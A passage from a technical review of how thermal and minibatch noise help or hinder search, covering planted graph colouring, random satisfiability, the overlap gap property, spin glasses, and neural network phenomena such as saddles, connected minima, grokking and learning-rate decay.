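A cold search fails because it gets stuck in glassy states, even though that calculation alone suggests it should do best. Glassy states are large groups of low-energy colourings that have almost nothing in common with the hidden one. The number of these groups grows exponentially with N, and the barriers around each grow in proportion to N, so the time to leave one is exponential in N. The name comes from glass, which also gets stuck in a disordered arrangement as it cools instead of forming a crystal.

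A search in a glassy state keeps moving, but more and more slowly. At T = 0.4, Angelini and colleagues compared the colouring at one time with the colouring some time later. The longer the search had already run, the longer the colouring took to change by a given amount, an effect physicists call aging. At T = 0.635, where the search was too hot, the colouring soon stopped resembling earlier ones, however long the search had run.

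Without noise, the search performs very badly on large graphs. It finds the hidden colouring only if the mean degree exceeds a threshold that grows roughly as ln N, whereas the best methods need a mean degree of 16 at any graph size.

### Noise from checking only some of the edges

The same experiment included a second kind of noise, modelled on the minibatches of stochastic gradient descent. For each proposed change of colour, the search draws a random fraction B of all the edges and accepts the change if it doesn't raise the energy on those edges. This rule doesn't use a temperature. A smaller B makes the search noisier, because the sample more often misses edges on which the change would raise the energy.

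In single runs on a graph with 10,000 vertices, the search recovered the hidden colouring at B = 0.90 but failed at 0.86 and 0.95. In the successful run, the energy plateaued for about 8,000 sweeps (a sweep is N attempted changes), then dropped abruptly as the search found the colouring.

The two kinds of noise are not exactly equivalent. With B = 0.9, a move that spoils one edge and repairs none is accepted only if the sample misses that edge, which has probability 0.1. The reverse move is always accepted. Under the Metropolis rule, the ratio of these two probabilities corresponds to T = 0.43. A move that spoils two edges and repairs one also raises the energy by 1, but it is accepted with probability 0.172 and its reverse with probability 0.991, a ratio that corresponds to T = 0.57. No single temperature fits both moves, so the search doesn't obey detailed balance with respect to a Boltzmann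 distribution.

In practice the differences seem to average out. Angelini and colleagues paired each B with the temperature that gave the same plateau energy, for example B = 0.928 with T = 0.47. The two methods then had nearly the same energy throughout the run, and the times they took to find the hidden colouring had nearly the same mean and spread. Both mean times grew roughly in proportion to N when measured in sweeps, so the total number of moves grew roughly as N².

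The matching also pairs B = 0.92 with T = 0.49, so the successful run at B = 0.90 would correspond to a temperature slightly above the theoretical limit of 0.491. This is probably because the limit is for infinitely large graphs and tends to be higher on finite ones. The experiment is good evidence that the strength of the noise matters more than its source in this problem. However, Angelini and colleagues did not test continuous variables, and they expect the best batch size to be much smaller when each variable interacts with many others.

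### Which trap an annealed search meets first

Annealing lowers the temperature through these limits, so the outcome depends on which it reaches first. If the hidden colouring starts to attract the search before the glassy states form, the search finds it and stays there as the temperature drops further. If the glassy states form first, they trap the search before the hidden colouring can attract it.

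Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi calculated that the temperature at which the hidden colouring starts to attract the search equals the temperature at which glassy states form when the mean degree is about 18. By the formula above, the first temperature is 0.49 for a mean degree of 19, 0.42 for 18 and 0.33 for 17. The second changes less, so it is the higher of the two below 18. In their simulations, which used 100,000 vertices and lowered the temperature by one ten-millionth per sweep, annealing always succeeded above a mean degree of 18, always failed below it, and gave mixed results at 18.

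Between 16 and 18, annealing therefore fails but belief propagation succeeds. Belief propagation keeps a probability for each colour at each vertex and repeatedly updates it from the neighbours' probabilities. It doesn't move through individual colourings, and the glassy states don't affect it. But it can give poor answers or fail to converge when a graph has many short loops, so a better version of annealing would still be useful.

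One improvement is to anneal two or more copies of the colouring at once and lower the energy whenever the copies give a vertex the same colour. This coupling favours large regions of good colourings, where the copies can be close together and still have room to move, and the region around the hidden colouring is larger than any single glassy state. At a mean degree of 17, ordinary annealing failed on all ten graphs, while two coupled copies succeeded on nine. The calculated threshold for coupled copies is about 16, the same as for belief propagation.

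Tests on small graphs can be misleading. At a mean degree of 17, ordinary annealing succeeded on every graph with 1,000 or 10,000 vertices and failed on every graph with 100,000. In small graphs, the search often starts to move towards the hidden colouring at a higher temperature than the formula predicts, before the glassy states form.

### Heat in continuous inference problems

Langevin dynamics has similar difficulties when it is used to recover a hidden signal. In *Marvels and pitfalls of the Langevin algorithm in noisy high-dimensional inference*, Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2018) studied the case where the signal is a long vector and the data are noisy measurements of products of two or more of its entries. They found that Langevin dynamics needs cleaner data than approximate message passing, a relative of belief propagation for problems where every variable interacts with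 every other.

Heat does not explain all of this difference. *Statistical physics of complex systems* (2024) reports that gradient descent, which has no heat, also needs cleaner data than message passing in the same kind of problem. *Passed & Spurious* (2019) finds that gradient descent slows down considerably even in a simple landscape, and takes longer to find the signal as the data get noisier.

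Comparing heat directly with plain descent can also mislead. *Langevin dynamics for high-dimensional optimization* (2024) considers data with several hidden signals. Its guarantee for Langevin dynamics is weaker than those that companion papers prove for gradient flow and stochastic gradient descent, which recover all the signals even when their strengths are close together. But the paper attributes the difference to the limits of its proof, because random motion makes small fluctuations harder to control mathematically. The colouring problem and the switches are clearer cases of heat doing harm, because the same search succeeds there at a lower temperature.

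### Random satisfiability

In the colouring problem, annealing either found the hidden answer or got trapped. Problems without a hidden answer can have a more gradual boundary. In random 3-SAT, each clause lists three of N true-or-false variables, chosen at random, with a value for each. An assignment satisfies the clause if at least one of the three variables has its listed value. The task is to satisfy all the clauses, and the energy is the number left unsatisfied.

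The difficulty depends mainly on the density, the number of clauses divided by N. Below 4.267, large random instances almost always have a solution, and above it they almost never do. At 3.86, the set of solutions breaks up into a huge number of separate groups, a change called the clustering transition. Physicists initially expected local search to fail above this density.

In *Algorithmic Thresholds in Combinatorial Optimization Depend on the Time Scaling* (2026), Angelini, Avila-González and colleagues measured where annealing fails. They lowered the temperature to zero in equal steps, with one sweep at each step, on instances with 1,024 to 32,768 variables. They averaged each measurement over 10,000 runs.

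They located the threshold by letting the number of sweeps grow with N. If it grows in proportion to N, the total number of moves grows as N². Larger instances then become easier to solve within the allowed time below a certain density, and harder above it. The curves of success rate against density for all sizes crossed at nearly the same point, at a density of 4.031 for 2N² moves and 4.045 for 8N². When the number of moves grew as N³, the corresponding point rose to 4.110.

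On instances with 100,000 variables, at a density of about 4.11, the fraction of unsatisfied clauses fell as the number of sweeps to the power −0.42. To solve an instance with N variables, annealing has to bring that fraction below about 1/N, which takes about N^(1/0.42), or N^2.4, sweeps. Each sweep makes N moves, so the total is about N^3.4 moves. Above 4.11, the fraction fell more slowly than any power law, which suggests that annealing there needs more than polynomial time.

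The pattern is similar for clauses with more variables:

| Variables per clause | Clustering transition | Limit of annealing on large instances | Limit of solvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.86 | 4.11 | 4.267 |
| 4 | 9.38 | 9.60 | 9.931 |
| 5 | 19.16 | 19.44 | 21.117 |

Annealing can find solutions beyond the clustering transition because that transition describes typical solutions. A search doesn't need a typical solution, and annealing seems to find an unusual minority of solutions that are easier to reach.

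A zero-temperature search, which never raises the energy but accepts moves that leave it unchanged, also does surprisingly well, solving random 3-SAT up to a density of about 4.04. Annealing with N² moves reaches almost the same density, but the greedy search needs only slightly more than linear time. Angelini and colleagues therefore suspect that the barriers in this range are mostly entropic. The search has to wander across large flat regions to find one of the few ways down, but it doesn't have to climb.

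This is still a conjecture, and it may not apply to longer clauses. With four variables per clause, the greedy search reaches only about 8.83, well below both annealing and the clustering transition. Changing how moves are chosen helps more than adding thermal noise or running longer. Focused Metropolis search first picks an unsatisfied clause and then proposes to flip one of its variables, so it never tries variables that appear only in satisfied clauses. With three variables per clause, it reaches 4.205 in linear time, while annealing reaches 4.11 in cubic time.

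### The overlap gap property

Experiments can only locate the limit of one algorithm at a time, but the overlap gap property can be used to prove that a large class of algorithms fails. An optimisation problem has this property if any two near-optimal solutions are either very similar or very different, and both kinds of pair exist.

For a single instance, such a gap creates a free energy barrier. If we choose one good solution and group all other states by their distance from it, the groups at medium distances contain only poor states, so their free energy is high at low temperatures. A local search must cross this region to get from one cluster of good solutions to another. Physicists call the free energy as a function of distance from the chosen solution the Franz–Parisi potential.

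A stronger version of the property also compares solutions of different instances, and it rules out algorithms that don't move through the landscape at all. The argument applies to stable algorithms, whose output changes only a little when the input changes a little. It has four steps:

1. Take a random instance and replace its random parts one at a time, until nothing of the original remains.
2. Run the algorithm on every instance in this chain. The first output is identical to itself, while the last should be almost unrelated to the first, because the two instances are independent.
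3. The output changes only slightly at each step, so somewhere along the chain it must be a medium distance from the first output.
4. If no near-optimal solutions of any two instances in the chain are a medium distance apart, the algorithm must have failed on at least one instance.

Langevin dynamics run for a fixed time, approximate message passing, and algorithms whose output is a low-degree polynomial in the data are all stable in this sense. The results often match what algorithms achieve in practice. In a sparse random graph with a large average degree d, the largest independent set contains a fraction of about (2 ln d)/d of the vertices. As Li and Schramm (2024) recount in *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property*, the best known algorithms reliably find sets half that large, and a version of the gap begins just above that size.

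That version compares more than two solutions at once. Kızıldağ's *Sharp Thresholds for the Overlap Gap Property* determines exactly where one such version begins in random satisfiability. With k variables per clause and m solutions, it begins at 1/m of the density at which solutions disappear, provided k is large. Comparing pairs therefore cannot prove that algorithms fail below half that density. For large k, the best known algorithms stop at a fraction of about ln k/(k ln 2) of the density at which solutions disappear, which is 6.6% for k = 100. Proving failure at that point with this version would require comparing about 15 solutions.

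The method also applies only partly to annealing. A Metropolis search is often provably stable if the number of sweeps stays fixed as N grows, but nobody has proved this when the number of sweeps grows with N, as it does in quadratic and cubic time. The overlap gap property therefore doesn't determine the annealing thresholds for random 3-SAT.

### Easy problems with a gap

Li and Schramm found that the gap also occurs in finding the shortest path between two points in a network, a problem students learn to solve in introductory algorithms courses. They studied random graphs in which each pair of n vertices is joined with probability C ln n/n, where C is a constant above 1. With high probability, two different near-shortest paths between the same two vertices share only a small fraction of their edges. Paths that shared half their edges would have to separate and meet again, or meet well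 before the end, which would create a short cycle near one of the two vertices. This is unlikely because such a graph has few short cycles.

By the four-step argument, no stable algorithm can find the shortest path with a very high success rate. Yet an ordinary algorithm finds it quickly by exploring outwards from the start. Li and Schramm also gave a polynomial of degree about ln n/ln ln n that identifies the edges on near-shortest paths with a success probability approaching 1. This polynomial is more sensitive to its input than the low-degree polynomials the argument rules out.

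A weak point in the argument is that it requires the algorithm to succeed on every instance in the chain. If the chain has 1,000 instances and the algorithm fails on one in 100, the failures may occur exactly where its output jumps from one cluster to another. This form of the argument therefore can't rule out an algorithm that works 99% of the time, which would be good enough for most users.

Koehler and Shin traced the barrier to how solutions are represented. They compared two versions of the problem. In the first, a state is a single path, and its energy is the path's length. In the second, a state is a tree that connects the starting vertex to every other vertex, and its energy is the sum of the distances from the start to each vertex along the tree. The lowest-energy tree contains a shortest path to every vertex, so solving the second version also solves the first.

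The landscape of paths has a free energy barrier that traps natural local searches, but the landscape of trees has none. In simulations on graphs with 100,000 vertices, the overlap between the old and new best trees declined smoothly as the random edges were gradually replaced, while the overlap between the old and new best paths to a fixed vertex dropped suddenly to zero. The shortest path either stays the same or gives way to a completely different one, whereas a tree can change some of its branches and keep others.

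A barrier in one landscape is therefore evidence about searches on that landscape, but it doesn't prove that the underlying task is hard. Clustering is even weaker evidence of hardness. Kızıldağ notes that the binary perceptron, a simple model of a neuron with weights of +1 or −1, has extremely clustered solutions even where polynomial-time algorithms find some of them.

### Stable optima are hard to find

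In *Strong Low Degree Hardness for Stable Local Optima in Spin Glasses*, Huang and Sellke (2025) strengthened the method. They showed that if an algorithm succeeds on one instance with probability q, then with probability at least about q^K it succeeds on every instance in a chain of K, and its output changes only gradually along the chain. If the probability that the gap is missing is smaller than that, the algorithm can't exist. This excludes even algorithms that succeed only 1% of the time, provided the gap is almost always present.

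In many random problems, the probability that the gap is missing shrinks exponentially with the number of variables. For shortest paths it shrinks far more slowly, roughly as a power of 1/ln n, so the stronger argument doesn't apply. Huang and Sellke tentatively suggest using this difference to judge when a gap indicates real difficulty. There are still exceptions, such as systems of random parity equations, which Gaussian elimination solves easily despite the gap.

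Their main result concerns spin glasses, models of disordered magnets. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, each of N spins is +1 or −1, and every pair has a random coupling that favours either equal or opposite values. The energy measures how far the spins are from satisfying these couplings. A local minimum is stable if flipping any single spin raises the energy by at least a fixed amount that doesn't shrink as N grows. At an ordinary local minimum, some flips may barely raise the energy.

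Two distinct stable minima can't be very close together. Suppose they differed in only a small fraction of the spins. In each minimum, the other spins would push each of these spins toward its current value by a clear margin, so the push would have to reverse between the two minima. Only the other spins that differ could reverse it, and if there are few enough of them, their combined influence is too weak. The possible distances between stable minima therefore have a gap just above zero.

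The model has exponentially many stable minima, but Huang and Sellke proved that no polynomial algorithm whose degree grows more slowly than N finds one with probability bounded away from zero as N grows. This holds even if a small fraction of the spins may violate the stability condition. A common rule of thumb treats polynomials of degree D as a stand-in for all algorithms that run in time about exp(D), which would suggest that finding a stable minimum takes exponential time. But the rule has known exceptions, so the theorem is not a lower bound on running time for all algorithms.

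They also studied Langevin dynamics on a continuous version of the model, where the spins can be any real numbers whose squares sum to N. In this version, a well is a point with almost no slope where nearly all the curvatures are positive by a fixed margin. They proved that at any fixed temperature and after any fixed time, the probability that the search is in a well is exponentially small in N.

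This complicates the picture of a search that falls into a well and waits for a large enough fluctuation. Kramers' formula assumes that the search has settled near the bottom. In these spin glasses, a search that starts without information about the couplings doesn't get that far in any time that stays fixed as N grows. Physicists expect it to remain in marginal regions, where many directions are almost flat and the energy falls ever more slowly. The search then slows because ways down become scarcer, and there may be no single barrier whose height determines how long the delay lasts.

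## Does escape from local minima explain how neural networks train?

If barriers governed the training of neural networks, runs from different random starts would end in separate wells, and training without noise would get stuck in worse ones. Experiments on large networks mostly contradict both predictions. A third prediction is that the wait to leave a bad well grows exponentially as the noise falls. The best evidence for this comes from a small network that its designers deliberately trapped.

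### More saddles than bad minima

Many researchers used to blame bad local minima when training stalled. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that saddle points were a more likely cause. At a local minimum, the loss must curve upwards in every direction. If an independent coin toss decided whether the loss curved up or down in each direction, the chance that a stationary point was a minimum would be about one in 1,000 in 10 dimensions and about one in 10³⁰ in 100 dimensions.

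Real curvatures, unlike coin tosses, depend on one another and on the loss. Dauphin and colleagues relied on a 2007 calculation by the physicists Bray and Dean for random functions of many variables. At high loss, nearly every stationary point of such a function has many falling directions. The share of falling directions shrinks as the loss decreases, so almost all local minima have values close to the global minimum.

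To find out whether neural networks follow this pattern, Dauphin and colleagues trained small ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. They looked for nearby stationary points with Newton's method, which divides the gradient in each direction by the curvature. Where the curvature is negative, this reverses the step and moves the search towards the saddle, which makes the method useful for finding saddles, though bad at avoiding them. Stationary points with higher loss did have a larger share of directions in which the loss curves downward. The Hessian's eigenvalues didn't match the theoretical distribution exactly, and many were near zero, which indicates broad plateaus.

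Their optimiser divides the gradient by the size of the curvature, ignoring its sign, so it escapes saddles faster. They tested it on a network with seven hidden layers that compresses and reconstructs images of digits. SGD stalled at an error of 1.0, and switching to the new method reduced it to 0.57, below the previous record of 0.69. However, the method lengthens steps in every flat direction, so it would also help in a long, shallow valley with no saddle. A test on a network that predicts text is more informative, because the new method worked there while a Newton method that damps negative curvature had little success.

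Later work weakened the case that ordinary saddles obstruct training, because gradient descent almost never converges to a strict saddle and a little noise removes the worst delays. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) notes that the comparison with random functions depends on assumptions, such as independent variables, that remain unverified for practical networks. In deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices and have no nonlinear steps, every local minimum is provably global. But that result covers only squared loss, and these networks can still have degenerate saddles.

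### Bad local minima do exist

A nonlinear network can have a bad local minimum even with a single weight. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, wx) and must learn to output 1 for x = 1 and 2 for x = −1. The neuron responds only to x = 1 if w is positive, and only to x = −1 if w is negative. The loss is half the total squared error.

| w | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = −1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
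| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| −2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

The point w = 1 is a local minimum behind a barrier of 0.5. Minibatch noise can't move the search away from this point, because the neuron fits the first example exactly and doesn't respond to the second. Both examples therefore have zero gradient, and so does any minibatch. Langevin noise would eventually carry the search across the barrier.

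Adding a second neuron removes the barrier. When both weights are positive and add up to 1, the loss is still 2, but the search could shift all the weight to one neuron without changing the loss. The other neuron could then turn negative and fit the second example. Plain gradient descent still can't find this route because the loss is flat along the valley. More neurons make a search less likely to start in the valley. With ten neurons and small starting weights of random sign, gradient descent fails to reach zero loss only if all ten signs agree, which happens about once in 500 runs.

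Furman and colleagues cite several proofs that bad local minima exist in nonlinear networks. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth showed in 1996 that even a single neuron can have exponentially many. *Spurious local minima exist for almost all over-parameterized neural networks*, a 2019 paper by Ding, Li and Sun, covers networks with more weights than they need to fit the data. These proofs show that bad local minima exist, but not how often training ends in one.

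### Low-loss paths between trained networks

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, searched for barriers in modern image classifiers, including one with about a million weights. They trained ten networks of each design from different random starts, on CIFAR-10 or the related CIFAR-100. The solutions were clearly different, since in the main designs the sets of test images that two networks misclassified overlapped by at most 70%.

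To connect two solutions, they placed a chain of networks along the straight line between them. They then moved each network downhill, but only at right angles to the chain, so that it couldn't slide back towards either end. Where the loss between neighbours was too high, they inserted more networks. In a typical run, the early rounds cut the highest loss on the path by a factor of five, and a smaller step size then halved it. By the end, the training loss along the path was close to its value at the two solutions, while the test error rose slightly. Finding a path took about as much computation as training a network.

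Ten solutions form 45 pairs, but nine paths can connect them all. If one path joins A to B and another joins B to C, the combined path from A to C peaks no higher than the higher of their two peaks. Garipov and colleagues independently found similar low-loss paths in the same year. Smaller networks can have high barriers. Draxler and colleagues describe an earlier study that found such barriers in a network with three hidden neurons, but the barriers disappeared when the researchers added more neurons.

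Theory supports this for large enough networks. As Huang and Deng recount, Nguyen proved that for sufficiently over-parameterised networks with piecewise-linear neurons, such as max(0, wx), the points with loss below any given level form one connected region. So the barrier from any point to a global minimum is zero. According to Furman and colleagues, proofs of this kind require extreme over-parameterisation.

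A path without a loss barrier can still be hard to find, as the two neurons in the flat valley show, and an entropic barrier can make finding it take exponentially long. The paths that Draxler and colleagues found also connect trained networks with low loss. They are strong evidence that good solutions don't lie in isolated wells, but they don't show whether training meets barriers earlier, at higher loss.

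### Training without minibatch noise

If SGD worked well because its noise carried it out of bad local minima, removing the noise should produce worse networks. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) tested this with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Full-batch training took 3,000 steps, compared with 117,000 for SGD.

Full-batch training reached 95.67% accuracy with randomly altered copies of the images, which are commonly used to get more from a small dataset. These copies bring back some randomness, so the experiment also used a dataset ten times larger but fixed in advance.

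| Data | Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | SGD, standard settings | 84.3% |
| Original images | SGD, tuned settings | 90.1% |
| Original images | Full batch, with clipping and regularisation | 89.2% |
| Fixed tenfold set | SGD | 95.2% |
| Fixed tenfold set | Full batch, longer training only | 88.4% |
| Fixed tenfold set | Full batch, with clipping and regularisation | 95.1% |

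Without clipping or regularisation, full-batch training was almost 7 percentage points behind SGD on the larger dataset. Adding both nearly closed the gap. Clipping limits the length of the gradient, and regularisation adds a penalty to the loss. Neither depends on random noise that could carry the search over a barrier, so barrier crossing is unlikely to be the reason for SGD's advantage on this task.

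The experiment covers only one popular benchmark, but one counterexample is enough to show that good generalisation doesn't require minibatch noise. Full-batch training still doesn't always decrease the loss smoothly. With large steps, gradient descent reaches the edge of stability, where its own oscillations keep it out of the sharpest minima.

### Hard targets without traps

A landscape can be too difficult for gradient descent even without traps, as in the tree tensor networks that Furman and colleagues studied. In these networks, small functions with adjustable weights form a tree, and each passes its result towards the root. Each function is linear in each input when the others are fixed. A tree with no branches is a deep linear network, but one with branches can compute logical functions. If (1, 0) stands for the bit 0 and (0, 1) for the bit 1, a function with two inputs has eight weights,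 enough to represent any two-input logic gate. A tree of n − 1 such gates can compute the parity of n bits.

Furman and colleagues proved, and checked by computer, that every minimum-norm local minimum is global whenever the network can represent its target. Weights have minimum norm if no other weights compute the same function with a smaller sum of squares. For example, the weights 8 and ½ have the same product as 2 and 2, but only the second pair has minimum norm. If training starts from a minimum-norm point, gradient flow preserves this property. Without minimum norm, bad local minima can exist, but every point short of the optimum still has a path to lower loss along which the loss never rises, so every barrier is zero in the min-max sense.

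Some targets still cannot be learned efficiently. Michael Kearns proved that no efficient method can learn the parity of an unknown subset of bits if it uses only averages over the data, as full-batch gradient descent does. With 50 bits, there are about 10¹⁵ possible subsets. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a guess that gets 49 of the 50 bits right scores no better than a random one.

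Furman and colleagues suggest that degenerate saddles cause the difficulty. They proved that a stationary point can fall short of the global minimum only where the network uses less than its full capacity, and one such point is the very flat saddle in the parity problem. The flatness comes from multiplication. Suppose k weights have to reach a product of 1, with loss ½(1 − w₁w₂…w_k)². The gradient for each weight contains the product of all the others, so as long as all the weights are small, they hold each other back. If every weight starts at 0.1, gradient flow needs these times to bring them to 0.9:

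| Number of weights | Time |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 9 | 1.4 million |

The loss falls the whole way. Furman and colleagues have not proved that training on parity passes near the flat saddle, so their explanation is still a conjecture. They did prove that a target can be hard to learn even when there is no barrier.

### A network held in a trap

The case for barrier crossing is stronger in an experiment where the researchers knew that there was a trap. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a deep linear network with three layers and 170 parameters. The data contained two features for it to learn, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8. They also added a penalty, β/2 times the sum of the squared weights. If λ is how much of the weaker feature the network has learned, that feature contributes

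L(λ) = ½(λ − 0.8)² + (3β/2) λ^(2/3)

The exponent is 2/3 because each of the three layers contributes a factor of λ^(1/3), and the penalty applies to the square of that factor. Learning a small amount of the feature reduces the error in proportion to λ. But for small λ, λ^(2/3) is much larger than λ, so the penalty outweighs the gain. The point λ = 0 is therefore a local minimum even when learning the whole feature would be better.

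Ersoy and Wiesner trapped the network by training it at β = 0.361, just high enough to make the weaker feature disappear. They then lowered β to 0.32 and continued training with minibatches of 64 and a learning rate (step size) of 0.08. The network recovered the feature abruptly after about 5,500 epochs, or passes through the data. From a random start, it learned both features in about 10 epochs. A network that started with neither feature needed more than 10,000 epochs and learned them one at a time.

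They also measured the escape time at five learning rates η between 0.0005 and 0.005, averaging over 50 runs at each. Kramers' formula predicts that the logarithm of the escape time is linear in B/η, where B is the batch size. The data fit a line closely (R² = 0.991), and its slope implied a barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05. But they calculated that the lowest path out of the trap rises by only 0.003.

Ersoy and Wiesner attribute this fiftyfold gap to the network's many other directions, in which the saddle is wider than the well. That can't be right, because in the Eyring–Kramers formula those widths affect the factor in front of the exponential, which doesn't depend on temperature. They can shift the fitted line up or down but can't make it steeper. A wider saddle would also make escape faster, not slower.

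Part of the gap seems to come from an arithmetic error. At β = 0.32, the formula above gives a saddle at λ = 0.093, with a rise of 0.028 instead of 0.003. The remaining factor of about five could come from the temperature estimate, which used the total noise over all directions. If only a small part of that noise acts along the escape route, the estimated temperature is too high, and so is the fitted barrier.

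A more serious problem is that, at β = 0.32, the same formula gives a lower loss in the trap (0.320) than at the other minimum (0.340, where λ = 0.343). Learning the feature gives a lower loss than staying in the trap only when β is below 0.295. The formula therefore can't explain why a network would leave the trap for good.

The straight line is also weaker evidence than its R² suggests. Lower learning rates take more epochs even without a barrier, because each step is shorter. If the escape time were proportional to 1/η, a straight line fitted to its logarithm at these five rates would still have an R² of 0.91. Ersoy and Wiesner never varied the batch size, and the five rates did not include the 0.08 used in the main experiment. The experiment shows clearly that a network's starting state can delay learning by thousands of epochs, but the evidence that the delay follows Kramers' formula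 is only suggestive.

### Grokking

Ersoy and Wiesner propose that barrier crossing explains grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it suddenly starts to perform well on new data. Power and colleagues reported grokking in 2022 in transformers (the type of network behind language models) trained on modular arithmetic.

To imitate grokking, Ersoy and Wiesner trained their linear network on only 25 examples, starting it in the trap with β set to 0.0025. The test error stayed well above the training error for about 1,500 epochs, and then both fell sharply. This only partly resembles grokking, because a linear network can't memorise these noisy examples and its training error never comes close to zero.

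Noise may not have caused this escape. The batch size was still 64, larger than the training set, so with ordinary sampling every step used the exact gradient. By their formula, the barrier at this β is also only about 10⁻⁸. Slow growth from small weights could produce the same delay. For example, if each layer's weight for the weaker feature started at 0.01, noiseless descent at their learning rate of 0.1 would take about 1,500 steps.

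Grokking doesn't require minibatch noise. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, observed it in a one-layer transformer with full-batch training. The network had to learn the remainder when sums such as x² + y are divided by 67. Half of the 4,489 possible pairs of x and y served as training data. The optimiser, AdamW, adapts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay, which steadily pulls all the weights towards zero.

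Rubin and colleagues had earlier described grokking as a first-order phase transition, like the freezing of water, with a free energy barrier between memorising and generalising networks. Zhang and colleagues looked for that barrier by estimating how much of the space of possible weights has each combination of training loss and test accuracy. Their sampler steers away from combinations it has already visited, so it also reaches rare ones. At low training loss, they found no scarcity of networks between the memorising and generalising ones, and the generalising networks took up far more space. The training loss also didn't have to rise on the way from memorising to generalising.

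They compare memorisation to the formation of a glass. The training loss falls so fast that the network ends up in a rare memorising state. It then moves slowly towards the far more common generalising states, because the gradients are tiny once the training loss is low.

This is good evidence against the barrier that Rubin and colleagues proposed, at least in this network. It doesn't rule out other barriers, because networks with the same loss and accuracy can lie far apart in weight space. Similarly, sorting the points of (x² − 1)² by height alone would hide the hump between its two wells.

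In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked how the weights moved during training on the same x² + y task. The distance the weights moved in 20 epochs dropped from about 1 to 0.01 within the first 100 epochs, and later to about 0.0001. When they copied a network and gave the copies slightly different random disturbances, the copies stayed more alike if the original had trained for longer. This resembles the aging of a glass. But the path was also almost straight during the long memorising phase, which looks more like slow drift than like a search moving back and forth inside a local minimum.

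Randomness can still speed up grokking. Whenever the path became too straight, Chan and colleagues swapped about 2% of the weights in a layer in random pairs, and undid the swap only if the training loss rose above its initial value. The network then generalised after about 650 epochs, compared with 3,000 for AdamW. Strong Gaussian noise also helped. Because the rule allows large increases in loss, the swaps work partly like a restart, so the faster learning doesn't show that there was a barrier to cross.

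Other explanations combine noise with flat valleys. *How to explain grokking* (2024) supposes that the network first descends directly to zero training loss, then wanders at random along the valley floor. If the descent takes 1,000 steps, a random walk over the same distance should take about a million, which matches some simulations. The paper also proposes a free energy barrier that shrinks with more training data, which would explain why larger training sets exponentially shorten the delay before the network generalises.

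Weight decay can produce a delay without noise or a barrier. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that with a small weight decay λ, gradient flow first settles at a stationary point of the training loss without the decay term. After a time of order 1/λ, it begins to drift slowly through such points towards smaller weights.

A model with two weights shows how this can look like grokking. It predicts ax₁ + bx₂, and its only training example has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and a target of 2. The true rule is a = b = 1, but any weights with a + b = 2 fit the example. If the weights start at a = 5 and b = −3, their sum stays near 2 while weight decay shrinks a − b as exp(−λt). For a test input of (1, 0), the error starts at 4. If an answer counts as correct when it is within 0.5, then with λ = 0.001 the model is wrong until about t = 2,080 and right after that,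 so its accuracy jumps even though the weights change smoothly.

Slow drift explains grokking in full-batch training better than a rare thermal escape does, because drift needs no noise. Noise may still help in other settings.

### Learning-rate decay as cooling

Language models usually train with a learning rate that rises briefly, stays high for most of the run, and then decays. The final decay often lowers the loss quickly, which can look like the last stage of simulated annealing. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, explain it without any barriers. Their model has two variables:

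ℓ(x, y) = c(y) + ½a(y)x²

The variable x crosses a steep valley, while y runs along its gently sloping floor, called the river. Noise keeps the search bouncing between the valley walls, so its average loss stays above that of the floor. With SGD, each steep direction adds ησ²/4 to the mean loss, where η is the learning rate and σ² is the variance of the gradient noise. This amount does not depend on the curvature a, and neither does the T/2 that thermal fluctuations at temperature T add in each direction.

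A high learning rate moves the search along the river faster but also keeps it higher above the valley floor. Lowering the rate lets the search sink toward the floor. The loss that disappears as the rate falls came only from the noise, and the search stays in the same valley throughout.

Liu and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. After 2,000 steps of warm-up, they trained for 7,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0006, then spent 1,000 steps lowering it to a final value η_min. Except at very low final rates, the final loss followed a straight line:

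loss = 3.145 + 110 η_min

At 0.0006, noise therefore accounts for about 0.066 of the loss. From the slope and the measured gradient noise, they estimated that the model has about 5 million steep directions, or 4% of its parameters. The estimate is rough because the calculation replaces the Adam optimiser with a simpler method that uses only the sign of each gradient. Bouncing in a valley should produce a straight line like this one.

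The best final rate was about 0.00005, not zero. A search with a very low learning rate takes such short steps that it has no time to reach the valley floor. For SGD in a valley of fixed curvature a, the best rate at each step follows from the spread v of the search around the floor. One step changes it to

v_{t+1} = (1 − η_t a)² v_t + η_t² σ²

Choosing η_t to minimise the right-hand side makes 1/v grow by the same amount, a²/σ², at every step. For small steps, the best schedule is then

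η_t = (η/2) / (1 + aηt/2)

The rate should drop to half at once and then fall roughly as 1/t.

The high plateau may also help training settle faster after the decay. Liu and Hu (2025), in *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics*, treat the learning rate as the temperature and average over the fast motion across the valley. This gives an effective landscape along the river, c(y) + (η/2) ln a(y), which favours places where the valley is wide. They show that on some landscapes of this kind, a search from a hotter plateau settles faster after the decay than one from a cooler plateau. They caution that few experiments have tested this on full language models.

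The optimal schedule is far faster than annealing over barriers allows. If aη = 0.01 on the plateau, the search takes 1,800 steps to reduce its height above the valley floor tenfold. Hajek's logarithmic schedule takes about 10²⁶ steps on the five-state line to lower the temperature tenfold, from 0.5 to 0.05.
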